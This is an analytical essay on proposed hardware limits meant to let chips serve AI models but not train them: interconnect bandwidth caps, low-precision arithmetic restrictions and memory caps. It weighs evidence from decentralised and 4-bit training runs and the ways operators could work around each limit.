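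The slowdown can also be smaller than a factor of 10 if training steps are longer. Covenant-72B's steps took 40 seconds each because each participant processed a lot of text per step, and with steps that long, the slowdown at 10 MB/s falls to about 3. Beyond a certain amount of text per step, though, extra text improves the model little, and Clymer expects longer steps to reduce the bandwidth needed by less than a factor of ten. Smaller models also need much less bandwidth. Each Covenant-72B participant sent about 2 GB of updates every 20 minutes, an average of 1.6 MB/s.

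Incoming traffic is harder to keep under a limit than outgoing traffic, so a strict inward cap adds real protection. Each participant in Covenant-72B downloaded everyone else's updates. With 20 pods and a trillion weights, that is about 520 GB per pod each round, which would take more than 14 hours at 10 MB/s. A server outside the pods could add up the updates and return a single sum, much as the central server in Douillard and colleagues' system does. But the pods would send updates for different weights, so the sum could cover nearly a third of all weights, and the server would have to compress it again, losing some accuracy.

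### How far these methods have scaled

Covenant-72B is the strongest public example of a finished model. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama on several other tests. The two models used different data, so the comparison cannot show how much the rare exchanges reduced quality. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

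Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, over links they assume upload at less than 110 Mb/s (about 14 MB/s). The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with their compression figure, because a 2 GB update would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. It is therefore not a safe basis for setting a cap.

Google's experiments are smaller but better controlled. Douillard and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights with both ordinary and low-communication training, using eight separate groups of chips for the latter, and found about the same quality. In one comparison at 5 billion weights, the low-communication model averaged 69.8 on text tests and the ordinary one 70.1. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model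 across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Google DeepMind (2026) announced that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

None of Google's runs came near the proposed caps. The method used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which for a trillion-weight model with two-byte gradients and ten-second steps would still be 2 GB/s, 16 times Lucid's cap. Most of the evidence for equal quality therefore comes from runs with moderate savings, and the run that showed extreme savings had no matched comparison.

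Two projects have gone beyond 100 billion weights, but neither is a finished model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes splitting a 100-billion-weight model across single A100 GPUs in five American data centres, with 48 GPUs in total. The run stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At its speed of 9,000 tokens per second, a trillion tokens would take three and a half years. Each GPU also had a typical upload speed of 107 MB/s, about 60 times what Lucid's cap allows per chip. DiLoCoX, at 107 billion weights, is a training framework, and its developer, 0G, contrasts it with Covenant-72B, which people can download and use.

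Exchanging less often makes the trained model worse, though how much worse varies between experiments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured the effect on links of 100 and 200 Mb/s, the slower of which is close to the 10 MB/s cap. With eight workers exchanging every 100 steps at 100 Mb/s, the chips spent 36 per cent of their time computing, and the model reached a perplexity of 18.65 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). With an exchange every 1,000 steps, the chips spent 85 per cent of their time computing, but perplexity was much worse, at 28.17. In the original DiLoCo experiments, exchanging every 500 steps made the model only slightly worse, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

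Adding more pods also reduces quality. By Epoch AI's reading of Google's scaling results, going from one pod to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 pods would need about six times as much computation as an ordinary run, and 1,000 racks would need nearly four times as much. For the 1,000 racks, combining this with the factor of 10 from the 10 MB/s cap would give a total slowdown of around 40. This is a long extrapolation, and it may be too pessimistic about the method, because Douillard and colleagues find that low-communication training compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

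In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. That is somewhat reassuring for an agreement that covers only frontier training. It is much less reassuring for the draft treaty, whose ban begins at 10^24 operations, because the decentralised run that trained Covenant-72B used almost half that amount.

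Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, and its main doubt is whether volunteers could gather enough chips this decade. An operator under an interconnect limit already has the chips, so the small size of today's internet training runs is weak evidence that a large data centre could not do the same at a larger scale.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the first model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is ordinary inference. It can take most of the chip time, and in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Epoch AI expects rollouts and other AI-generated data to absorb much of the computation in very large projects. The chips that generate rollouts don't need fast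 links to the chips that update the model. An industry talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends moving rollouts out of the training cluster for this reason.

Clymer raises the most serious objection to interconnect limits, which is that reinforcement learning can be split between capped and hidden chips. Suppose 95 per cent of a country's chips are in declared data centres under a cap and 5 per cent are hidden. The declared chips generate rollouts, which fit under the cap because they are text. The hidden chips, which have no cap, calculate the updates. Most rollouts teach the model little, so the hidden cluster can skip all but the most informative few per cent. Clymer concludes that reinforcement learning might continue at nearly its old efficiency.

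In INTELLECT-2, the largest public run of this kind, more than 800 scattered machines helped train a 32-billion-weight model. Epoch AI reports that inference used four times as much computation as training. At that ratio, a 5 per cent hidden cluster could use only about a fifth of the declared chips. Clymer's argument requires a ratio of nineteen to one, which means discarding far more rollouts, and according to the post, performance starts to suffer when developers keep only one in sixteen. The argument is plausible at nineteen to one, but nobody has shown it working at scale.

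The new weights also have to get back to the declared pods. Clymer assumes that a developer can divide a 100 GB model into about 32 independent parts of 3 GB, each on its own server. At 100 kB/s, a part takes about eight hours to arrive, whereas developers normally update the model every few minutes. Clymer thinks the delay would be tolerable because rollouts are getting longer. If the model cannot be divided, the transfer is slower still. A trillion weights at one byte each take 28 hours to enter a pod even at 10 MB/s. But an operator who trains only a billion added weights would have to send 2 GB, which takes a little over three minutes at the same speed. An interconnect limit therefore hinders reinforcement learning more when it changes a whole large model than when it changes a small part of one.

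Clymer proposes checking what the declared chips compute. If inspectors could confirm that more than 95 per cent of that computation was genuine serving, the remainder could produce few more secret rollouts than the hidden chips could generate by themselves. Clymer also thinks that frequent memory wipes, or recomputing a sample of outputs very accurately, would be enough. In the post, Clymer first called it an open question whether such checks were feasible at short notice, but in a later note judged that they were and expected prototypes of some within months.

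A smaller hidden share would also help. If it were 0.1 per cent, a nineteen-to-one split would use only 2 per cent of all chips, slowing training by a factor of about 50. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, the factor would be 200. Keeping the share that low would be hard. Clymer notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military assets had a median error of about 15 per cent.

Finding every hidden chip would not completely close this route, so the checks on computation would still be needed. If a model's training state fits in one pod, that pod could calculate the updates while other declared pods generate the rollouts. A single pod can calculate only so many updates, which limits the size of each project.

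### Why the cap needs a review clause

How much a cap in MB/s slows training depends on how far training traffic can be reduced. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 calculation allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction. Covenant-72B has since achieved about 4,400-fold, or 2,200-fold relative to the two-byte gradients they assumed. On that two-byte baseline, a further reduction of less than fivefold would reach their 10,000-fold allowance, and another improvement like those since DiLoCo could achieve it.

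Clymer sees no fundamental reason why training must involve so much communication. The text used to compute a gradient can be a million times smaller than the gradient, so in principle a pod could send the text instead. This would save less than it seems, because the receiving pod would have to repeat the whole calculation to recover the gradient, which using several pods is meant to avoid. But Clymer's broader case doesn't depend on this saving. For example, different pods might learn different subjects and merge their results only every few weeks, and nobody knows how well that could work.

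Much of the progress in low-communication training will come from large developers that have no interest in cheating but have good commercial reasons to improve it. Google developed its latest method chiefly to keep training going when chips fail. In Douillard and colleagues' simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight loosely connected groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and warned that many proposals for regulating AI depend on decentralised training staying far behind.

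The parties could write the desired slowdown into the agreement and recalculate the cap from the best methods known. For a 100-fold slowdown on a trillion-weight model, the cap would be about 0.9 MB/s by today's figures. The clearest reason to lower the cap would be a controlled comparison in which a model trained with less traffic per weight matches an otherwise identical model trained normally on the same data. Another strong reason would be a run that kept its quality across hundreds of pods, since Covenant-72B used 20 and Google's quality comparisons used eight. A leading developer's decision to train its main models this way despite having fast links would also be strong evidence. The parties shouldn't wait for a frontier-scale demonstration, because by then the cap would already have failed.

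The parties can lower the cap only to the level that serving needs, and faster chips keep raising that level. To restrict training further, they would have to shrink the pods, compress the serving traffic or add checks on computation. There is some evidence for taking those measures immediately. Larger pods make more training possible without any outside traffic, which a lower cap does not prevent. Better selection of rollouts also lets a smaller hidden cluster direct more declared chips, and a lower cap would only delay this.

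Reviews would also have to be frequent. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around the stricter checks, but doesn't stand by that estimate if AI systems are doing much of the research. In that case, an annual review could come too late, particularly if the developers with the best methods have stopped publishing them.

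## Can low-precision arithmetic rule out training?

Limiting a chip to low-precision arithmetic would not prevent training, and would probably slow it by less than a factor of two. In June 2026 NVIDIA released a model with 550 billion weights that it had trained using 4-bit arithmetic in most of its layers. Developers had long believed that training needed 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, while serving works with 4 or 8 bits, so a chip without the wider formats might have been able to serve a model but not train one. A precision limit would have an advantage over an interconnect limit, because it would apply inside every pod and would not weaken as developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

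### Floating-point numbers, integers and rounding

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give its digits. More exponent bits widen the range of possible values, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between them. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, also has 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers almost the same range with much larger gaps. INT8, an integer format, has no exponent, so its values run from −128 to 127 in equal steps.

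FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. Ignoring the sign, it can hold only eight values:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

To make so few values useful, software gives each small block of numbers a shared scale. The industry format MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 numbers. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has a more precise scale for every 16. If the largest number in a block is 0.012 and the scale is 0.002, the chip stores that number as 6. A value of 0.0004 in the same block becomes 0.2, and the nearest FP4 value is 0. With this scaling, any number smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its block rounds to 0.

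A model can be served with rounded numbers because its weights stay fixed, so the developer can round them once and test the result before releasing it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers), according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot applied the rounding during fine-tuning so that the model could adapt to it.

Rounding can stop a weight from changing during training. Suppose a chip stores a weight in FP4 as 3, with a scale of 1, and each training step should raise it by 0.01. The first step gives 3.01. The neighbouring FP4 values are 3 and 4, so the chip stores 3 again, and the second step starts from the same place. After 100 steps the weight should have reached 4, but it is still 3.

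Developers usually solve this by keeping a master copy of each weight in 32 bits and adding the updates to that. The master copy moves to 3.01, then 3.02, and once it passes 3.5 the FP4 copy changes from 3 to 4. They also use stochastic rounding, in which the chip rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the distance to each neighbour. It would round 3.01 up to 4 one time in a hundred:

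0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.01

Stochastic rounding gives crude individual results that are correct on average. Developers apply it mainly to gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* that ordinary rounding turns a disproportionate number of small gradient values into zeros.

### How training moved to 8 bits and then 4

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A layer with weights W and input X needs three multiplications in each step:

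output = X × Wᵀ

gradient for the input = (gradient for the output) × W

gradient for the weights = (gradient for the output)ᵀ × X

Serving needs only the first multiplication, but a circuit that can do it can also do the other two. Low-precision training methods run these multiplications in a narrow format and keep the steps that need more precision in wider ones.

In December 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that a leading model could be trained with most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). The model, DeepSeek-V3, became the base for DeepSeek-R1. The main difficulty was that a few unusually large values can cause all the values that share their scale to be rounded coarsely. DeepSeek limited this loss of precision by giving each run of 128 activations its own scale (LMSYS, 2026). It kept the master weights, attention, normalisation and output layer in 16 or 32 bits.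 LMSYS, a group that develops open-source AI software, has since run reinforcement learning with 8-bit arithmetic in both the rollouts and the weight updates, leaving selected values in BF16.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares a 12-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, with the same model trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's prediction error was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 and the FP8 model 62.62. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, at 56.7 against 59.5, but the researchers suspect this gap was partly noise.

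Training failed when all the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) ran in FP4, so the researchers left 16 per cent of them in BF16, mostly near the end of the network. They also needed 16-bit or 32-bit formats for attention, normalisation and the output layer, and FP32 for the master weights, the running totals of gradients and the optimizer's values.

NVIDIA then used the method on a far larger model, which it describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The model has 550 billion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight for each token, the run took:

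6 × 55 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^24 operations

That is more compute than DeepSeek-R1 took to train and over six times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. To estimate how much 4-bit training reduced quality, NVIDIA copied the unfinished model at three points, switched each copy entirely to BF16 and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. The 4-bit run's error was on average less than 0.4 per cent higher than the copies' error. This is a weaker test than training two models from the start, as NVIDIA did at 12 billion weights. The 4-bit run also became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix that, so the 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause.

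Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with slightly more total weights but less use of 4-bit arithmetic. The model has 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active for each token. The company used NVFP4, a 4-bit format, only in the forward pass of the expert layers, where a mixture-of-experts model selects which weights to use. The backward pass ran in MXFP8, an 8-bit format.

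| Model | Weights | Work done in 4 bits | Main steps in wider formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's test model | 12 billion | Forward and backward passes in 84% of linear layers | Other linear layers, attention, master weights, optimizer |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | Forward and backward passes in most layers | Last 16 of 108 layers, attention projections, embeddings |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | Forward pass in expert layers | Backward pass (8 bits) |
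| Dory | 4 billion | Linear-layer multiplications for 4.5 trillion tokens | Master weights, optimizer, gradient totals |

The last row comes from *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a run that used the 4-bit format even in the first and last layers. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, also made no exception for the final layers. They gave the block scales a wider range and trained an 8-billion-weight model on nearly 190 billion tokens, with a lower final error than NVIDIA's method. Both models are small, and Dory's developers switched to BF16 for the last part of training, but the need for wide formats in particular layers seems to be shrinking. Wide formats are harder to eliminate for the master weights and the optimizer's values, so to rule out training, a chip would have to be unable to do 32-bit addition by any means.

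Developers also have a commercial reason to train in the formats used for serving. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* reports that its method made pretraining 8 per cent faster and reinforcement learning 20 per cent faster than using MXFP8 throughout. The finished model can also run in 4 bits without a separate conversion.

### Emulating the missing formats

If a chip lacks a wide format, software can build it from narrow ones. For example, every whole number from −255 to 255 can take the form

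64a + 8b + c

where a, b and c are whole numbers between −4 and 4. The number 100 is 64 × 1 + 8 × 4 + 4. FP4 can hold all the values that a, b and c need. To multiply two such numbers, the chip multiplies each of the three parts of one by each of the three parts of the other, then adds the nine products with the right scales.

BF16 has eight significant binary digits, including one implicit digit, so three FP4 numbers can match its precision for the largest values in a block. Smaller values lose some digits because they share the block's scale. A fourth FP4 number would recover some of those digits but raise the number of products per multiplication to 16.

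FP4 circuits are much faster than BF16 ones, which offsets at least part of the slowdown from needing nine multiplications. The table shows each chip's peak FP4 speed divided by nine, in units of 10^15 operations per second. The GB300 speeds come from Thinking Machines Lab. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives the FP4 speeds of the other two chips and the improvement in 16-bit speed from GB200 to Rubin.

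| Chip | Native BF16 | Native FP4 | BF16 emulated with FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.1 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Rubin | about 4 | 35 | 3.9 |

On Rubin, emulated BF16 would in theory run almost as fast as native BF16. NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's FP4 and FP8 circuits but left the BF16 circuits unchanged. Chu and colleagues suggest it did so because it believes most training and serving will move to the narrower formats. NVIDIA's ordinary chips are therefore becoming more like the restricted chips that an agreement might require.

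These are peak speeds, which real jobs fall well short of, and splitting and recombining the numbers takes extra time. GB300's FP4 circuits are three times as fast as its FP8 circuits, but NVIDIA measured a speedup of only 1.73 times when it used them to train Llama 3.1 405B. But emulation already works well in a related case. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library can split each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers and add up nine products, which is faster on recent chips than using the native FP32 circuits.

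An operator would need to emulate only part of the work. Suppose 15 per cent of the matrix arithmetic needs BF16 and the rest runs in FP4. On a GB300, one BF16 multiplication takes as long as six in FP4, and an emulated one takes as long as nine:

with native BF16: 0.85 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.75

with emulated BF16: 0.85 + 0.15 × 9 = 2.20

Removing the BF16 circuits would make this part of training about 26 per cent slower. If the agreement allowed FP8, the slowdown could be smaller, because NVIDIA's researchers recommend either BF16 or MXFP8 for the sensitive final layers.

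The 32-bit steps are an even smaller obstacle. Dory's developers used about 6.3 million tokens per training step. At six operations per token, that is 38 million operations for each weight. The optimizer then needs roughly 20 more per weight, and summing the gradients takes at most 768, one for each text in the step. Even if emulation made these extra operations a hundred times slower, they would add only about 0.2 per cent to the total. The chip's memory can store 32-bit numbers whatever its arithmetic circuits support, and the operator could also run these steps on ordinary processors, of which a Rubin rack contains 36.

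### Would stricter limits on arithmetic work?

An agreement could go further and allow only integer circuits for matrix multiplication. This would do little harm to serving. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) compared two versions of a language model of 125 billion weights, one with 4-bit weights and the other 8-bit. The KL divergence between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.0534 when the 4-bit version used 16-bit activations and 0.0557, about 4 per cent higher, when it used INT8 activations.

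But integer circuits can also run training. Researchers have trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with INT8 matrix multiplication in both the forward and backward passes, giving each small block of numbers its own scale, much as the FP4 methods do. These models were much smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra, so large-scale integer training would carry some risk for an operator. The risk is modest because integer circuits can also emulate wider formats by splitting numbers into parts.

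Narrow accumulators would interfere with matrix multiplication rather than with weight updates. An accumulator holds the running total while a chip adds up the products. NVIDIA's current chips produce this total in FP32. If the accumulator had only eight significant binary digits, adding 1 to a total of 256 would leave it unchanged, because 257 would round back to 256. Every later product of that size would also be lost, just as the small weight updates were.

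DeepSeek faced a milder version of this problem. Its NVIDIA H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, so its engineers moved the partial totals to the chip's general-purpose circuits after every 128 products and added them there in FP32. An operator with even narrower accumulators could move the totals more often, but this would take more time. Narrow accumulators would also affect serving, because a forward pass adds up the same long lists of products. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, a single total can include 8,192 products. An accumulator too narrow for training would therefore either make the model's answers worse or force the operator to use the same workaround for serving.

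Removing stochastic rounding would not impair serving, since serving rounds to the nearest value. Evidence is mixed on how much training needs it. NVIDIA's researchers found it essential for their 12-billion-weight model. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion weights, reports that leaving it out of one method raised the error only from 2.1814 to 2.1830.

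Software can do stochastic rounding even on chips without hardware for it. To round 3.01 stochastically, a program adds a random number between 0 and 1 and then rounds down, which gives 4 one time in a hundred. Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker AMD trained a 20-billion-weight model on chips with no FP4 circuits, using simulated MXFP4 arithmetic and stochastic rounding. After 16,128 steps, the model's error was 3.335, compared with 3.328 for BF16. The run covered only about 2 billion tokens, so it is better evidence that software can do the rounding than that the method suits long runs.

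The remaining option is to remove wide arithmetic from the whole machine, including its general-purpose circuits and ordinary processors. But serving uses wide arithmetic too. NVIDIA says that on its older Hopper chips, which have no FP4 circuits, the serving software for Nemotron 3 Ultra combines 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Steps such as normalisation also usually run in 16 or 32 bits. Even with the wide circuits removed, the operator could rebuild wide arithmetic from narrow integers, as programmers did on the 8-bit home computers of the 1980s.

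None of these limits looks strong enough for an agreement to rely on. At best, one could serve as a small additional obstacle in chips that someone is designing anyway. Even then, it would reduce training speed on a GB300-like chip by perhaps a quarter, whereas a 10 MB/s cap on bandwidth between pods slows low-communication training of a trillion-weight model about tenfold.

### Testing which formats a chip supports

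An inspector could start by giving the chip numbers that BF16 can hold but FP8 can't. BF16 represents 1 + 1/128 exactly, but the FP8 format NVIDIA used for its comparison model has only 3 mantissa bits and rounds it to 1. If the chip multiplies this number by 1 and returns it unchanged, the machine can produce results with more than FP8 precision.

A correct BF16 result does not show whether the chip used native BF16 circuits, because emulation with FP4 would give the same answer. The inspector would also have to time a large multiplication. A GB300 running near 2.5 × 10^15 BF16 operations per second must be using native circuits, since emulation reaches at most 1.7 × 10^15. On Rubin, native and emulated speeds are nearly equal, so timing would help little. Measuring power use might help, because emulation replaces each multiplication with nine, which should take more energy. But the inspector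 would need reliable measurements from a chip known to have no BF16 circuits for comparison.

Speed tests can prove that a circuit exists but not that one is absent, because firmware might have switched it off for the inspection or it might respond only to an undocumented instruction. Finding an inactive circuit would not prove cheating, because chipmakers routinely include spare parts. Chu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Vera processor has 91 cores but uses only 88, so that a few faulty cores do not ruin the chip. All three accelerators in the speed table have BF16 circuits, so an agreement covering existing hardware would depend on disabling those circuits. The inspector would then have to establish whether the operator could turn them back on.

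A laboratory could look for hidden circuits directly by taking sample chips apart layer by layer and comparing images of them with the design. This destroys the samples, and a Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors to check. The manufacturer would have to share its closely guarded designs, and the inspector would need assurance that the samples matched the chips left in the data centre.

Built-in counters are a cheaper way to record what a chip has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to use the counters in NVIDIA's H100, which already track arithmetic operations and instructions. Ansari considers this the weakest of three designs for metering computation against a hostile operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware and NVIDIA built them for debugging. Even an accurate counter would show mostly FP4 multiplications during a 4-bit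 training run, much as it would during serving.

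## Can a memory cap rule out training but not serving?

A memory cap alone cannot rule out training, because an operator can spread the work over more chips. If the agreement also limits how many chips share fast links, the cap restricts how large a model each group of linked chips can train. A cap is attractive because training takes 8 to 32 times as much memory per weight as serving. But serving also needs memory for users' conversations, and with many long conversations it can need as much as training.

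### What fills a chip's memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in the same package. Its very wide, short connection to the processor makes it much faster than ordinary memory. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has eight stacks, which hold 288 GB in total. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), NVIDIA has lowered the GPU's listed memory speed from 22 to 19.2 TB/s. At that speed, the GPU can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds.

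Serving depends heavily on memory speed, because the chips have to read the weights again each time they add a token to the answers in progress. In training, the chips use each reading of the weights for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. A cap on memory speed would therefore hurt serving more than training, so the cap would have to be on memory capacity instead.

Conventional training takes 16 bytes per weight:

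2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (master copy) + 4 + 4 (two optimizer values) = 16

Lucid Computing assumes that training with an aggressive low-precision method takes 8 bytes per weight, which favours a cheating operator. The method could, for example, store the weight and gradient in one byte each and the other three numbers in two bytes each. Training also needs room for intermediate results, though the chips can save space by discarding some and recomputing them. Serving takes one byte per weight in an 8-bit format and half a byte in a 4-bit format.

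The KV cache comes on top of the serving weights. For every token of a conversation, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each of several parallel units called heads. In a conventional model the size per token is:

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B's key-value cache takes about 0.5 MB per token (2 vectors × 126 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes), so a conversation of 32,000 tokens fills 16.5 GB. Moonshot's hybrid model needs only about 735 MB for the same length.

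The table applies these figures to a model with a trillion weights. The last column shows how many Rubin GPUs are needed just to hold the data.

| Use of memory | Size | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Training state, conventional | 16 TB | 56 |
| Training state, aggressive | 8 TB | 28 |
| Serving weights, 8-bit | 1 TB | 4 |
| Serving weights, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 2 |
| 1,000 conversations of 32,000 tokens, hybrid cache | 0.7 TB | 3 |
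| The same conversations, cache like Llama's | 16.5 TB | 58 |

### Why a cap per chip does little

If an agreement limited every accelerator to 48 GB, a sixth of a Rubin GPU's memory, holding the conventional training state would take 334 chips instead of 56. Developers already divide training across far more chips than that, so an operator with thousands of the capped chips could still train the model, with some loss of efficiency.

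A shortage of HBM may soon show how buyers cope with less memory per chip. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is testing versions of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, with much less memory. One has only 192 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Li expects buyers may have to reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs.

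The cap has more effect if only 72 chips share fast links. At 48 GB each, they have 3.5 TB in total, enough to hold the training state of a model with 216 billion weights at 16 bytes per weight, or 432 billion at 8 bytes. An uncapped Rubin rack has 20.7 TB, enough for 1.3 to 2.6 trillion weights.

A memory cap would also strengthen an interconnect limit. DiLoCo and similar methods require every pod to hold the whole training state. If the state does not fit, the operator has to split the model between pods, which must then send intermediate results over the slow links between them for every token. Lucid Computing's design relies on this obstacle. A model ten times larger than its pods are meant to serve would need the memory of 36 to 71 pods.

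A memory cap limits the size of a model, but not how much it is trained. Covenant-72B has a conventional training state of about 1.2 TB, a third of the capped pod's memory. The cap would not have prevented training it on slightly more than twice as much text, which would have passed 10^24 operations, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. The cap would also do little to prevent fine-tuning that adds only a small number of new weights.

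### What a tight cap costs in serving

The capped 72-chip pod has about 2.5 TB left for conversations after loading a trillion 8-bit weights. That is enough for 3,300 conversations of 32,000 tokens with Moonshot's hybrid cache, but only 148 with a cache like Llama's. An uncapped Rubin rack could hold about eight times as many with either cache.

Serving fewer conversations at once makes each answer more expensive. Each time the chips read the weights, they produce the next token for every conversation in progress, so when that reading takes most of the time, halving the number of conversations nearly doubles the cost per token. Longer conversations also raise the cost, because fewer fit in memory. If each conversation is a million tokens long, the capped pod could hold roughly 100 with the hybrid cache and four with the conventional one.

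Chu and colleagues write that context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account) are growing towards millions of tokens, while agents multiply the number of conversations. They think HBM alone can no longer hold all the caches. If the parties set a cap to suit today's most compact models, operators of other models would have a reason to ask for more memory, which could also hold a training state.

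### Ordinary memory and disks

An inspector who counted only HBM would miss most of the memory in a rack. According to Lucid Computing, a GB200 rack has 30.5 TB of fast memory, of which 13.5 TB is HBM. The rest is attached to the CPUs that manage the GPUs. In a Rubin rack, each of the 36 CPUs has roughly 1 to 1.5 TB. Together they have 37 to 55 TB, about two to three times the rack's HBM.

Offloading means keeping part of the training state in this slower memory. The master copy and optimizer values are good candidates because the chips need them only once per step. For a trillion weights they take up 12 TB, which the processors have to read and rewrite, so 24 TB moves in each step. Each processor's memory can transfer about 1.2 TB/s, or 44 TB/s across the rack:

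24 TB ÷ 44 TB/s ≈ 0.55 seconds

In a ten-second step, that delay is about 5 per cent. If the GPUs also transferred each layer's gradients as soon as they computed them, they would need to keep only the 2 TB of weights and some intermediate results, which could fit in the capped rack's 3.5 TB of HBM. A 48 GB cap on the GPUs would therefore do little to stop one rack from training a trillion-weight model, unless the agreement also capped the processors' memory.

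Disks are slower but still usable. A Rubin rack has 72 slots for small drives at the front of its trays. If each drive moved 14 GB/s, the rack would move about 1 TB/s, and moving the same 24 TB would take 24 seconds per step. Even if the GPUs waited the whole time, training would take only about 3.4 times as long. Lucid Computing recommends that operators declare each pod's storage, and that the agreement cap that storage and let inspectors check it.

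Storage outside the pod is a smaller concern while the interconnect limit holds, because sending 12 TB across the boundary once at 10 MB/s would take two weeks. But NVIDIA now offers a separate storage system for KV caches, with its own network. An operator would want fast access to it for legitimate reasons, and that would mean putting it inside the pod. It could then also hold optimizer values.

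### Would chips sold for serving be any safer?

Some chipmakers now sell accelerators for only one phase of serving, either prefill or decode. Their memory differs from that of general-purpose GPUs, and an agreement might try to permit only these chips. The table shows how many of each it would take to hold a trillion-weight model.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for 8-bit serving weights | Chips for 16 TB training state | Status |
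|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin, for comparison | 288 GB HBM | 4 | 56 | Racks reaching customers |
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB on the chip | 2,000 | 32,000 | In production |
| Rubin CPX, original | 128 GB GDDR7 | 8 | 125 | Dropped |
| Rubin CPX, revised | 168 GB HBM | 6 | 96 | Reportedly due in early 2027 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB HBM | 8 | 125 | Announced for early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB HBM | 7 | 112 | Announced for late 2026 |

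Training takes about 16 times as many chips as holding the serving weights, whichever chip the operator uses. Using a chip with less memory increases the number needed for both jobs in the same proportion.

NVIDIA licensed the LPU design from the startup Groq in December 2025 for $20 billion, and the chips went into full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Each LP30 chip has no HBM and keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast type of memory that takes up much of the chip's surface. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM. In a test described in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the rack ran Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, at 3,431 tokens per second for a single user, about four times the speed of the next-fastest public service.

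The same memory makes the LPU a poor choice for serving many people. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) explain in *Nvidia* that the weights soon fill the SRAM and leave little space for KV caches. They judge LPUs alone uneconomic for serving at scale, which is why NVIDIA pairs them with Rubin GPUs. A normal installation would therefore include GPUs that can train.

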